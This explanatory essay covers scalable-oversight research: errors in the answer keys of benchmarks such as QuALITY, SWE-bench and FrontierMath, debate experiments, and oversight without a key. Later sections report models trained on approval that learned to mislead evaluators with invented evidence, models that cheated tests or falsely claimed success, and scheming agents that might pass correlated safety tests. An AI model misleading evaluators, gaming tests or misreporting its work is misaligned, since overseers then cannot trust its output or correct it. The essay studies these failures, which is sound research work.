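| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Untimed readers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 48.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% (a team score) | 28.2 ÷ 44.9 = 63% |
| Teams | 50.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% | 36.0 ÷ 43.5 = 83% |

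Only the second row compares scores of the same kind. The 93.5% comes from a majority vote among three untimed readers, so the first row compares individuals with a group. A single untimed reader would probably score lower. If that reader scored 88%, for example, individuals would have closed 72% of the gap instead of 63%.

The match between the teams is still approximate. Bowman and colleagues used teams of four and weighted their votes by confidence. They multiplied the probabilities that the four members gave each option and chose the option with the highest product, so a member who was guessing, with 25% on every option, had no influence.

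A bigger limitation is that each condition had only 100 questions, so chance could move the 86.0% by about 7 percentage points in either direction and the 50.0% by about 10. The two conditions also used different questions, so one batch may have been easier. Allowing for this, and for the 367 questions behind the 93.5%, the teams closed between two thirds of the gap and all of it. That range doesn't account for having only four participants. The chatbot clearly helped, since a 36-point improvement is far too large to be luck, but the 83% is only a rough estimate.

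The key was also needed to detect overconfidence. On the 89 questions where the team vote using the chatbot reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the team was right 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues reported the same kind of ratio for model judges, calling it "performance gap recovered". For human judges, the ratio depends heavily on the accuracy assumed for people who have access to the full story, whom the team didn't test. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time. The team cited Pang and colleagues' figure of 89% for untimed readers on the HARD subset, but expected the true figure to be higher because they had kept only questions on which those readers were unanimous. Debate closed 97% of the gap if accuracy with the full story is taken to be 89%, and 70% if it is taken to be 100%.

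### Why debate failed in 2022 and worked later

Neither 2022 debate experiment found any benefit from arguments. Michael and colleagues found a benefit in 2023 with human debaters, though not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found one with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version. Human judges in their test were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The test included 953 judgments, but on only 47 questions. All these models are now well out of date, so the scores don't show how well today's models would debate.

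Parrish and colleagues suggested in April 2022 that the lack of back-and-forth might be why debate hadn't worked, but adding a second round in October made no difference.

More importantly, the baseline for debate changed. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the quotations, so the experiments tested whether arguments added anything to the evidence. In 2023 and 2024, the experiments mainly compared debate with consultancy. Debate can easily be better than consultancy and still be no better than a few well-chosen quotations.

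Khan and colleagues tested quotations without arguments, but only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was considerably more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade it. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read. So some of the success of debate in 2024 may have come from the quotations, which a program had checked against the story. Quotations had also been the only thing that helped in April 2022.

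## Finding errors in the key and correcting for them

Some of the key's answers are wrong, so a judge can lose points for a correct answer. How much this matters depends on how many of the key's answers are wrong and whether judges tend to make the same mistakes as the readers who made the key.

### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose a judge chooses between two options and picks the right one with probability a, while a share e of the gold labels is wrong. Suppose also that the judge is just as likely to be right on the questions with wrong labels as on the others. The judge can match the key by being right where the key is right, or by being wrong where the key is wrong:

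measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 86%, and a perfect judge scores 95%. Someone who guesses still scores 50%. The measured difference between any two methods is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Here that factor is 0.9, so a true ten-point advantage is measured as nine points.

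An experimenter who knows e can undo this:

a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' test scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the corrected figures would be 92% and 81%, and debate's advantage would grow from 10 points to 11. The evidence for debate would be no stronger, because the margin of error would grow by the same factor.

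The formula assumes that one of the two options is right. But if the gold label is wrong, the correct answer may be one of the two QuALITY options that the researcher left out of the debate. In that case, both debaters defend false answers, and the judge can't pick the right one.

### When the judge and the key make the same mistake

It is doubtful that judges and keys go wrong independently. Careful readers tend to slip where a story is misleading, and a hurried judge may well slip in the same place. The following invented example has 1,000 two-option questions, 50 of them with wrong gold labels:

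| | Right on the 950 sound questions | Right on the 50 key errors | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who shares the readers' misreadings | 855 | 5 | 86% | 90% |
| Judge who reads better than they did | 855 | 45 | 90% | 86% |

The worse judge scores four points higher, and the correction formula would raise both scores without changing their order.

When a debate question has a wrong gold label, the supposedly honest debater is defending a false answer. If debate works as its proponents hope, the judge will side with the opponent and be marked wrong. Key errors therefore lower measured accuracy most when the oversight method is good.

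Michael and colleagues reviewed their judges' mistakes by hand and attributed 13% of those in human debates (about three cases) and 4% of those in human consultancies (about one case) to a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong gold label. They reviewed only judgments that had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any judge who was fooled into agreeing with a wrong label.

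Their judges had some protection from errors in the key, because they were instructed to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. A judge who noticed a bad question could still guess the intended answer. But then the score partly measures how well judges guess a writer's intentions, which has little to do with supervising an AI system.

### How many of QuALITY's labels are wrong

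The best starting point for estimating the key's error rate is the check in which new untimed readers disagreed with the key on 6.5% of questions. If the new readers and the readers who produced the key made mistakes independently, they would rarely both be wrong about the same question, so 6.5% would be roughly the sum of their error rates. The key's error rate would then be 6.5% if the new readers made no mistakes, or about 3.3% if both groups were equally reliable.

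The key should be more reliable than the new readers' answers, because it rests on four to six votes per question, including the writer's, while the new readers had three. Pang and colleagues had also already removed the most contested questions. This suggests around 3% of the key's labels are wrong, or slightly fewer. The estimate is rough because, allowing for chance, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 4% to 9%.

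The assumption of independence also looks doubtful. During data collection, individual untimed readers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time. If each reader had erred independently 8.8% of the time, a majority of three would have been wrong on only about 2% of questions, and the key on even fewer. The two groups would then have disagreed on less than 3% of questions instead of 6.5%. The 91.2% is somewhat inflated because those readers' own votes helped make the key, but even 87% accuracy predicts disagreement of only about 5%. Errors probably cluster on questions that mislead several careful readers at once.

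Both groups will have misread some of those questions in the same way, and the comparison can't detect that. If both groups misread another 4% of questions in the same way, the key's true error rate would be about 7%, but the measured disagreement would still be about 6.5%. Adding more readers of the same kind would not reveal these shared errors.

Nobody seems to have published a full audit of QuALITY's key. The closest thing is a survey by Michael and colleagues, whose debaters had read the stories and rated the marked answer after each debate, on a scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards incorrect 3% of the time. Counting half of the arguable cases as wrong, the researchers estimated that a judge could score at most about 92.5%.

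That result is worrying because every original untimed reader had chosen the gold label on these questions. Requiring unanimity removes questions where one or two readers slipped, but it keeps those where every reader made the same mistake, and 59% of these questions had only three readers. But the ratings are also imperfect, because the debaters had just argued for one side and saw which answer was marked correct before they rated it.

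### Why the HARD questions contain more errors

Oversight experiments mostly use the HARD subset, which probably has a higher error rate in its key than the full dataset, because timed readers tend not to choose an answer that the key wrongly marks as correct.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 questions have wrong gold labels, and that most timed readers disagree with the key on 90% of those and 48% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for QuALITY.

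| | Wrong gold label | Sound gold label | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | 36 | 461 | 7.2% |
| EASY | 4 | 499 | 0.8% |

The result depends heavily on the 90% figure. Timed readers match a wrong label when they make the same mistake as the untimed readers, and a line near the start of a story that suggests a wrong answer could easily mislead both groups. If timed readers disagreed with only 60% of the wrong labels, about 5% of HARD questions and 3% of EASY ones would have key errors.

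Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the same effect in ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled from scratch. About 11% of the 50,000 original labels he tested were wrong. He then kept only the images that image classifiers got wrong, as the builders of hard benchmarks do. Of the images that one classifier missed (about a quarter of the total), 28% had wrong labels. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would be looking for.

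Guo links the error rate before and after such a filter with a simple formula:

error rate among the questions kept = overall error rate × share of wrong labels kept ÷ share of all questions kept

With the illustrative QuALITY figures, this is 4% × 0.90 ÷ 0.497, or 7.2%. The formula also implies that a filter that keeps half of the questions can at most double the error rate, so HARD must be far less contaminated than Guo's strictest selection.

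Human checking after the filter may also help. For ImageNet-A, a hard benchmark, people picked out clear images from those a classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. ImageNet-A also uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may account for some of the difference. QuALITY's readers likewise voted on whether each question was clear, and Khan and colleagues checked their questions by hand.

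### How researchers audit a key

Re-reading every question takes about as much work as making the key again, so auditors now use AI models to find the questions worth re-reading. Several strong models answer the whole benchmark. A program lists the questions on which they agree with one another and disagree with the key, and people re-examine those. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts the results into three categories: model errors, correct answers that the grading program rejected, and faulty problems or reference solutions. Grading programs rarely make mistakes on multiple-choice tests, so the error there is usually in the models' answer or the key.

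How often the key turns out to be at fault depends on how good the model is. With 1,000 two-option questions, 4% of labels wrong and independent mistakes, the numbers are:

| Model's true accuracy | Questions on which it disputes the key | Disputes in which the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 344 | 8% |
| 90% | 132 | 27% |
| 96% | 77 | 50% |
| 99% | 49 | 80% |

The model that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022 scored at most 66.9% on QuALITY. If people had checked the key wherever a model that accurate disagreed with it, they would have had to go back to hundreds of stories to find a couple of dozen errors. With a model that is right 99% of the time, most of the disputed questions are worth correcting.

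Human review is still needed when several models agree, because models often make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three fairly small models on 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 of them, all the readable answers matched each other but differed from the key. However, when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. The researchers therefore call the 134 questions candidates for review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach. Of three suspect questions its researchers checked by hand, only one had independent evidence that the label was wrong.

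The method also works badly when there are only two options, because models then often agree by chance. Someone auditing the questions for a debate experiment should give the models all four of the original QuALITY options.

### What the 2026 audits found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and checked by experts. In a second review of a random sample, other experts found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumes an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

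Epoch AI then used AI to help check the problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

The first expert review found roughly an eighth as many errors as the later one. The later figure may include fixes to minor faults, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. When a problem takes hours or days to solve, a reviewer can easily accept a plausible but wrong solution. QuALITY is much easier to check, because the answer is in a story that takes half an hour to read, so its error rate can't be inferred from the 42%. But the 42% does show that a human spot check can badly underestimate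 the error rate.

OpenAI audited two sets of programming tasks in which automated tests serve as the answer key. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the first audit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and three experts reviewed each one before its release. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most often, the tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name.

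The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that were audited. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share could be higher because the other 362 tasks didn't get this review, but we can't tell from the audit by how much.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

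*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit posted on the forum LessWrong, drew 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and examined them with help from Claude, Anthropic's model. The most common fault was lenient tests that barely checked the required function. An auditor who starts from the tasks that models fail will rarely find this fault, because a model passes a lenient test even when its work is bad. The LessWrong audit relies heavily on one model's reading of the tasks, so its individual verdicts deserve some caution. But OpenAI's engineers found the same kind of fault. Tests that checked too little were the issue they selected most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

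Errors in an answer key tend to spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older datasets reappearing in newer benchmarks built on them, sometimes in many variants, because their creators had treated the original labels as settled. Oversight researchers have reused QuALITY in the same way, so two experiments that agree may be relying on the same wrong labels.

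### When a key can no longer rank systems

The clearest sign of errors in the key is that scores stop rising just below the level a perfect system would reach. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If nobody could fairly pass the 82 faulty tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Two leading systems can then differ by fewer tasks than are faulty, and their ranking may depend on which faulty tasks each happens to pass.

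A score above that level is more worrying, because it suggests that the system has memorised the key. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. The model had apparently memorised it from the software's release notes. The same could happen with QuALITY, whose training and development labels are public. A model that had memorised those labels would reproduce the key's errors too.

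A third check is to have people re-read a sample of the disputed questions without knowing which answer is the gold label. If they choose the model's answer as often as the key's, the key is no more accurate than the model, as in the 96% row of the table above. Such a key can still be used to identify systems much worse than the best ones, but not to rank the best ones. The QuALITY experiments described above all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are as accurate as the key.

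Errors in an answer key often make scores misleading while leaving rankings roughly right. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. When Guo rescored the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected labels, the top ten models moved by at most two places, even though 32% of those images had had no correct label. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, removing 140 suspect questions changed the average gap between two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Comparing two oversight methods on the same questions is therefore safer than measuring how close one method comes to perfect accuracy.

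### The risk of letting models choose what to re-examine

If reviewers check only the labels that differ from a model's answers, they miss every error that the model shares with the key. Suppose a key has 40 errors and the model makes the same mistake on 15 of them. Reviewers check the other 25 and correct them all, but the 15 shared errors stay in the key and the model's wrong answers are marked correct. The audited key therefore overstates the model's accuracy, and a better reader who answers those 15 questions correctly loses 15 points.

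Every correction that results from a dispute also changes one of the model's answers from wrong to right, so its score can only go up. The increase was usually deserved in the audits above, because the labels really were wrong. The danger is greater in an oversight experiment, which tests whether the model can persuade people of false answers. If the people rechecking the labels see the model's argument first, it may persuade them as it persuaded the judges, and the model's mistake then becomes the gold label.

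An experimenter can reduce this risk by using different models for the audit than for the experiment, and by hiding the gold label and the models' answers from the re-readers. OpenAI partly did this by asking its engineers to form their own view of a task before looking at the automated analysis.

The experimenter should also have people re-read a random sample of the questions that no model disputed, because she has no other way to estimate how many of those have wrong labels. Suppose an experiment uses 200 questions and the models dispute 20 of them, of which 8 turn out to have wrong labels. People then re-read a random 60 of the other 180 and find one more error. That suggests about three errors among the 180, so about 11 of the 200 labels, or 5.5%, are wrong. One error in 60 is weak evidence, though, and the 180 could easily contain a dozen.

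Whoever corrects the key needs to settle the corrections before seeing which oversight method they favour. Guo recommends reporting accuracy on both the original and corrected labels, so readers can see how much of a result depends on the corrections.

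## What is lost when no slower reader knows the answer

An experimenter can correct a faulty answer key because someone can reread the story. Rereading doesn't help on a superhuman task, where no human can reliably confirm the answer, so the experimenter has to manage without a key for every purpose it served.

### What happens to each of the key's jobs

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure accuracy or calculate any figure that depends on it. They can't work out how much of the gap between the judges and the untimed readers a chatbot has closed, because they can't score either group. They also can't tell whether a judge's reported 99% confidence is justified.

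The experimenter also can't measure the false positive rate, which matters most when developers train a model on the judges' verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

False positives may also be most common where outcomes are hardest to check. *OSReward* (2026) tests AI models as judges of other models that operate a computer. On one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, and these clustered in applications where the result is hard to verify. When a task ran past 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and their false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task succeeded. A hurried person who looks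 only at the end of a long piece of work has much the same problem. The researchers could measure the increase in false positives only because they had a record of which tasks had succeeded.

In a debate, the answer key determines which debater defends the correct answer. Without it, a researcher can still make two models defend different answers, but she doesn't know which of them, if either, is defending the correct one. Elasky and colleagues don't assign sides. Instead, one model proposes its own answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Researchers could run that format on a superhuman task, but to find out whether the critic had helped the judge, the team still needed puzzle solutions and test cases for programs.

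Judges get no feedback on which arguments to distrust. Bonuses for correct judgments become impossible too, which leaves only bonuses for agreement.

It also becomes difficult to tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. In QuALITY, a question was hard if timed readers mostly got it wrong while untimed readers agreed on the answer. Suppose five judges split three to two on whether a research plan would work. Three of them may have missed a subtle flaw, or the question may be too vague to have an answer. With a story, the experimenter can give people another hour and see whether they converge. On a superhuman task, they may stay divided even if the question is clear, or converge on the wrong answer. Dropping every question that divides people would probably remove the hard ones, but keeping them all would leave the ambiguous ones in.

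### One experiment, first without its key and then with it

The figures that remain, such as approval, can be badly misleading, as a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues shows. The team used RLHF to train two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option QuALITY questions and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

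The 35 reading evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the story. The 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged outputs on 250 questions.

The experiment had three set-ups, each with a different training reward. In one reading set-up, the reward came from a model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers (the "task-specific" reward). In the other, it came from a model of general preferences, learned from a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. In the programming set-up, a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program in a pilot.

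After training, approval on reading rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward and by 9.4 with the general reward. On programming, it rose by 14.3. Evaluators put in no less effort than before. On reading, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Without an answer key, a developer would have only these figures and would conclude that the training had worked all three times.

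With the key, the results look like this:

| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but the models became more convincing when they were wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time.

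The set-up with the smallest rise in approval had the largest rise in both kinds of error. The evaluators probably also accepted fewer correct answers there, which would have kept approval down. So a developer couldn't even have used approval to identify which training run had done the most damage.

In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and it was clearly laid out, with a mistake that was easy to find. On reading tasks, the trained model invented evidence that evaluators found more believable than the untrained model's, and it contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer.

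Wen and colleagues also trained models on the key itself, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. A developer who couldn't see the key and compared the two kinds of training by approval would pick the worse one. On a superhuman task, she couldn't run this comparison, because there would be no key to train on.

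### Criticism and newer evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training set-up. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, that left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. For most questions, training could therefore teach the reading model little except how to sound right, because it couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one.

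Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and made that model reason before answering. In the general-reward set-up, accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the original result looks fragile, though it isn't clear which change removed it.

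The researchers who reran the work tested only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluators, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study. They found that text was cut less severely in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but question how strongly ordinary RLHF produces the effect.

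The original team replied that they limited information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair defence of the reward model, but a weaker one of cutting the stories for the model in training, since scalable oversight is about models that know more than their overseers. In this experiment, the trained model usually had less of the story to learn from than its human judges later had available.

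I would therefore not use the 24-point rise in false positives to predict what RLHF does to a large modern model. But the experiment still shows that approval can rise when correctness doesn't, whatever the cause. Chandna and colleagues also needed the QuALITY key to make their case, because they couldn't have known without it that accuracy had reached 72%. But they first became suspicious because the original starting model had answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which is odd even without the key.

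Newer evidence comes from much stronger models but doesn't repeat the experiment. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites companies' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Testers can measure this behaviour because they know beforehand that the tasks are impossible, so any claim of success must be false.

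### Can a method tested with a key be trusted without one?

Researchers test oversight methods on questions about science fiction that have an answer key, in the hope that a method that works there will also work where there is no key. Bowman and colleagues designed their version of sandwiching around this hope, with an inner loop and an outer loop.

In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what they could have achieved by supervising the model themselves. In the outer loop, researchers use that comparison to improve the oversight method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any method of this kind is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

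The answer key is part of the outer loop. A superhuman task has only the inner loop, so people have to stop when they feel convinced, and nobody can tell them whether they should be. The goal is therefore a method that lets them complete the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment only partly tested this, because participants could talk to the chatbot but not retrain it, and seeing the correct answers gave them outer-loop information while they were still in the inner loop. The team planned to let later participants practise on a different task instead.

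The argument for trusting such a method has roughly these premises:

1. The method gives accurate results on tasks that have a key.
2. Tasks without a key are similar in whatever makes the method succeed or fail.
3. The model behaves the same way on both.

If all three hold, the method should work on a superhuman task, just as a thermometer tested against known temperatures should work in a room whose temperature is unknown. But a language model, unlike the air in a room, might behave differently when there is no independent way to check the result.

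Experiments that use an answer key can show only that an oversight method works on tasks that have a key. Even if a method succeeds on all 20 kinds of task that researchers try, it could still fail on up to about 14% of all kinds, at the 95% confidence level, and that assumes the 20 are a random sample. They can't be, because researchers can only choose kinds of task that have a key.

QuALITY's answer key leaves out the 11.6% of questions that slow readers disputed or found unclear. If an oversight method scores 86% on the rest, and every dropped question had a right answer, its accuracy on the full set could be between 76% and 88%. That uncertainty is tolerable for questions about stories. On a superhuman task, however, even agreement among slow readers isn't evidence that they are right, so every question lacks a trusted answer, as the dropped questions do in QuALITY.

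A researcher can settle some of the disputed questions with extra effort and test the method on those. If the method stays accurate as questions become more contested, that is some evidence that it is also accurate on questions slightly beyond the ones she can settle, but much weaker evidence for questions far beyond them.

Lack of time may differ from lack of ability. Elasky and colleagues offer the best reply to this old worry about time limits. Their judges were weaker AI models that could see the whole problem and the whole answer. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%.

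Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts compared with consultancy in three of five pairings, and cut their false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. So a method can sometimes help across a gap in ability. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made no difference. The critics there were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less for themselves once a critic was involved.

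Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call transfer to tasks without automatic checks a hypothesis. The critics in these experiments could also point to something definite, such as an input on which a program fails, while a superhuman task may offer no objection that the judge can check. The researchers suggest auditing two things before using the method: whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. Transcripts can show whether the judge verifies claims, but finding out whether the critic beats the judge requires an answer key.

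The tasks also differ in how familiar they are to the model. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their chatbot already had some training on the task. They expect oversight to matter most when a model does something substantially different from what it was trained to do.

**The model may behave differently where nobody can check it.** This seems to me the most serious objection, because a model could pass every test that has a key and still fail afterwards. It may learn to do this without any secret plan if training rewards it for being right on checkable tasks and for being convincing on uncheckable ones. Wen and colleagues' experiment, despite its flaws, resembles a small version of this. Training on the key made the models more accurate, while training on imitated approval mostly made them more convincing.

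Researchers can partly answer this by testing a method against a model that is trying to mislead people. Bowman and colleagues think debate is well suited to such tests because a debater with the wrong answer has a reason to present the most misleading case it can. If judges still find the truth, the method has passed a harder test than catching an honest model's mistakes. But results from a model told to mislead may not apply to one that learned to mislead by accident. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that worked on planted deception did little better than chance on their own models, which had not been told to mislead.

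### Research tasks on which experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply these worries to a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making more advanced AI systems safe. At each stage, people and agents together estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that agent, and it helps assess its successor.

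Some of this work has clear standards, such as writing code for an experiment, but some doesn't, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Reasonable experts disagree about that kind of question, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment about it is often systematically flawed. QuALITY's rules would have excluded many of these questions from the answer key.

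Training on human approval would leave in place the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't know to look for them. In one example, an agent names the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

The argument also concerns errors that occur together. Agents share training data, methods and assumptions, and human reviewers share biases, so ten reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one. Suppose a safe agent passes each of ten tests 80% of the time, and a scheming agent passes each 40% of the time. If the agent is equally likely to be safe or scheming at first, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming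 agent passes as often as a safe one. After the same ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%.

Without an answer key, researchers can't check past assessments to see whether the tests failed together, so somebody has to guess how closely the errors are related. Existing oversight methods don't solve this. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into smaller claims that a judge can check, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining uncertain and related judgments is itself a hard judgment.

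One reply is that science has always worked without an answer key. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but say that safety research may not get the same chance to correct its mistakes, because the evidence of a mistake could be a harmful system already in use. In Bowman and colleagues' terms, the outer loop would then run only after the system had caused harm.

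This is an argument, not an experiment, so it shows how a confident safety assessment could be wrong without anyone noticing, but not how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. They want researchers to test oversight methods on tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for non-experts, and on finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data. Both have known answers, so they would make useful tests, but a method that passed them would still have to work on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

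## Keeping a human key with better-informed answerers or weaker overseers

When models become too good for an answer key, researchers can keep using human answers for a time by finding better-informed people to write the key or giving its writers an AI assistant. They can also keep an ordinary key and replace the human judge with a weak AI model. The gap in ability between the overseer and the system then lies below human level, where people still know the answers.

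### Specialists in place of patient readers

QuALITY's untimed readers know more than its timed judges only because they have longer with the story. In GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the difference in knowledge comes from training instead. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, asked people who had or were studying for a PhD to write difficult questions in their own field. Another specialist in that field answered each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a different specialist answered the new version. Three skilled scientists from other fields then tried the question. They could search the web freely but couldn't use AI assistants.

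On GPQA, specialists chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average but scored only 34% (guessing would give 25%). Another half hour would probably not have helped them much. The outsiders are therefore a better stand-in for an overseer who can't follow an argument than for one who has run out of time.

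The drawback is a less secure key. New untimed readers matched QuALITY's key on 93.5% of questions, whereas GPQA's specialists disagreed with the writer about a third of the time, and it is hard to know who was wrong in each case. The 74% figure doesn't resolve this, because a specialist who changes her mind after reading the writer's explanation gives weaker support than one who reached the same answer alone. A good explanation can also persuade people of something false. The team therefore picked out a stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, of 198 questions on which the specialists backed the writer and most outsiders failed.

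When GPQA came out, the best GPT-4 set-up scored 39%, between the outsiders and the specialists, as sandwiching requires. By late 2025, OpenAI's leading model had passed 90% on GPQA Diamond. The specialists' 65% comes from a broader set of questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model is clearly no longer between the two groups. Where its answer differs from the key, either could be wrong. GPQA is still useful for testing the oversight of weaker models, but hiring specialists kept a human key ahead of the best models for only about two years.

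### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions span several fields, so no single specialist can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each specialist what they can rule out in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't the heart.

Suppose an AI model has to choose among four diagnoses, each from a different branch of medicine. For each patient, the researcher picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the diagnosis in that specialist's field is correct. The researcher gets an ordinary gold label if the specialist says yes, and is left with three possible diagnoses if the specialist says no.

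The researcher can estimate the model's accuracy from the "no" answers alone. Let A be the model's accuracy and K the number of options. If the model is right, its answer can't be the one that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is a random draw from the same K − 1, so the two coincide with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). This gives

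match rate = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

where the match rate is how often the model picks the ruled-out option. Rearranged, it becomes

error rate = (K − 1) × match rate

With four options and a match rate of 5%, the model's error rate is 15%.

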